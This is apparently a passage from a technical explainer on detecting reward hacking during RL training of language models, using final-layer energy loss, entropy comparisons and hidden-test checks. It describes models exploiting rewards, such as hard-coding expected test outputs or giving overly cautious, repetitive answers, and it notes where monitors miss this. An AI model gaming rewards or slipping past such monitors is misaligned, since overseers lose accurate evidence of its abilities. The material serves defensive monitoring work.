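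The strategy-collapse index described earlier needs the same kind of follow-up, and simulation helps only with loopholes that earlier runs have exploited.

#### Energy loss in the final layer

A monitor can also use measurements from inside the network. In *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define the energy of a layer's input or output as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. Energy loss is the input's energy minus the output's, averaged over the tokens of a response.

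In one study, four language models with seven or eight billion parameters were trained using learned reward models for dialogue and summarization. Energy loss in the final layer rose steadily during training, and it rose most in responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking, which were typically too cautious or repetitive. Penalizing changes in energy loss also improved the results. With Llama3-8B on one set of helpfulness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the model trained with this penalty in 76% of comparisons and those of the model trained with the standard method in 7%.

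Miao and colleagues argue that high energy loss limits how closely a response can relate to its prompt. Their theorem gives only an upper bound on relevance, so a response's relevance need not fall when the bound does. A program that hard-codes the expected outputs of a weak test suite is also highly relevant to its prompt and might show no unusual energy loss. Their experiments used learned reward models, so it is unclear how well energy loss would reveal reward exploitation when a program checks the responses. Energy loss also rises in normal training, so a team would need a baseline for each model.

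#### Entropy patterns on individual problems

Entropy can also help identify which problems a model trained on. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models* that low entropy alone is an unreliable sign, because reinforcement learning also lowers entropy on problems the model has never seen.

The method has the model answer a problem, then shows it that answer and asks it to solve the problem in a different way. It records the entropy at each token of both responses and compares the two sequences. If the sequences are very similar, the model has probably stuck to one solution path, which suggests that it earned rewards on that problem during training.

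To test this, Tao and colleagues put some benchmark problems into the training data and left others out. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen training problem scored higher than a randomly chosen unseen one, where guessing gives 50%. The average over four benchmarks was 70% for one seven-billion-parameter model and 64% for another, compared with 59% and 54% for the best existing methods. Some of the benchmarks are small. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, half of them used in training, so its 72% result has a standard error of about 9 points.

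The method cannot prove that a particular problem was in the training data, and it would also flag a problem the model had learned to solve legitimately. It is more useful for checking the monitoring. If test problems have leaked into training, the test is no longer independent, and a high score is poor evidence of ability.

### What a monitoring team can infer

Entropy alone can show that a policy is narrowing faster than in earlier runs, but not whether the model is exploiting the reward. Steady or recovering entropy doesn't rule out exploitation either. When the reward measures the model's confidence, falling entropy adds almost no information, because the reward already reflects much the same thing.

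The team needs to measure the gap between the reward and the task, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines as the true value of a response minus its measured reward. The team can't compute the true value from the policy's probabilities, so it needs a second source of evidence that plays no part in training, such as hidden tests, known answers or human review.

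The check should cover the training prompts as well as new ones. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority vote was wrong from the start. After 100 steps, the vote was wrong on every training problem and the measured reward was still rising. Yet accuracy improved on two separate mathematics benchmarks, so a team that looked only at those would have missed the exploitation.

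A few hundred rewarded responses per checkpoint are enough to detect a growing exploit. If a stricter test rejects 2% of 400 rewarded responses at one checkpoint and 8% of 400 at a later one, the difference is about four times its standard error. The checks also need to be frequent, because the shortest warning in the agent study was 13 steps, and a team that checked every 20 steps could miss it. Saving a checkpoint at each check is equally important, because changing the settings after the collapse did not reverse it in that study.
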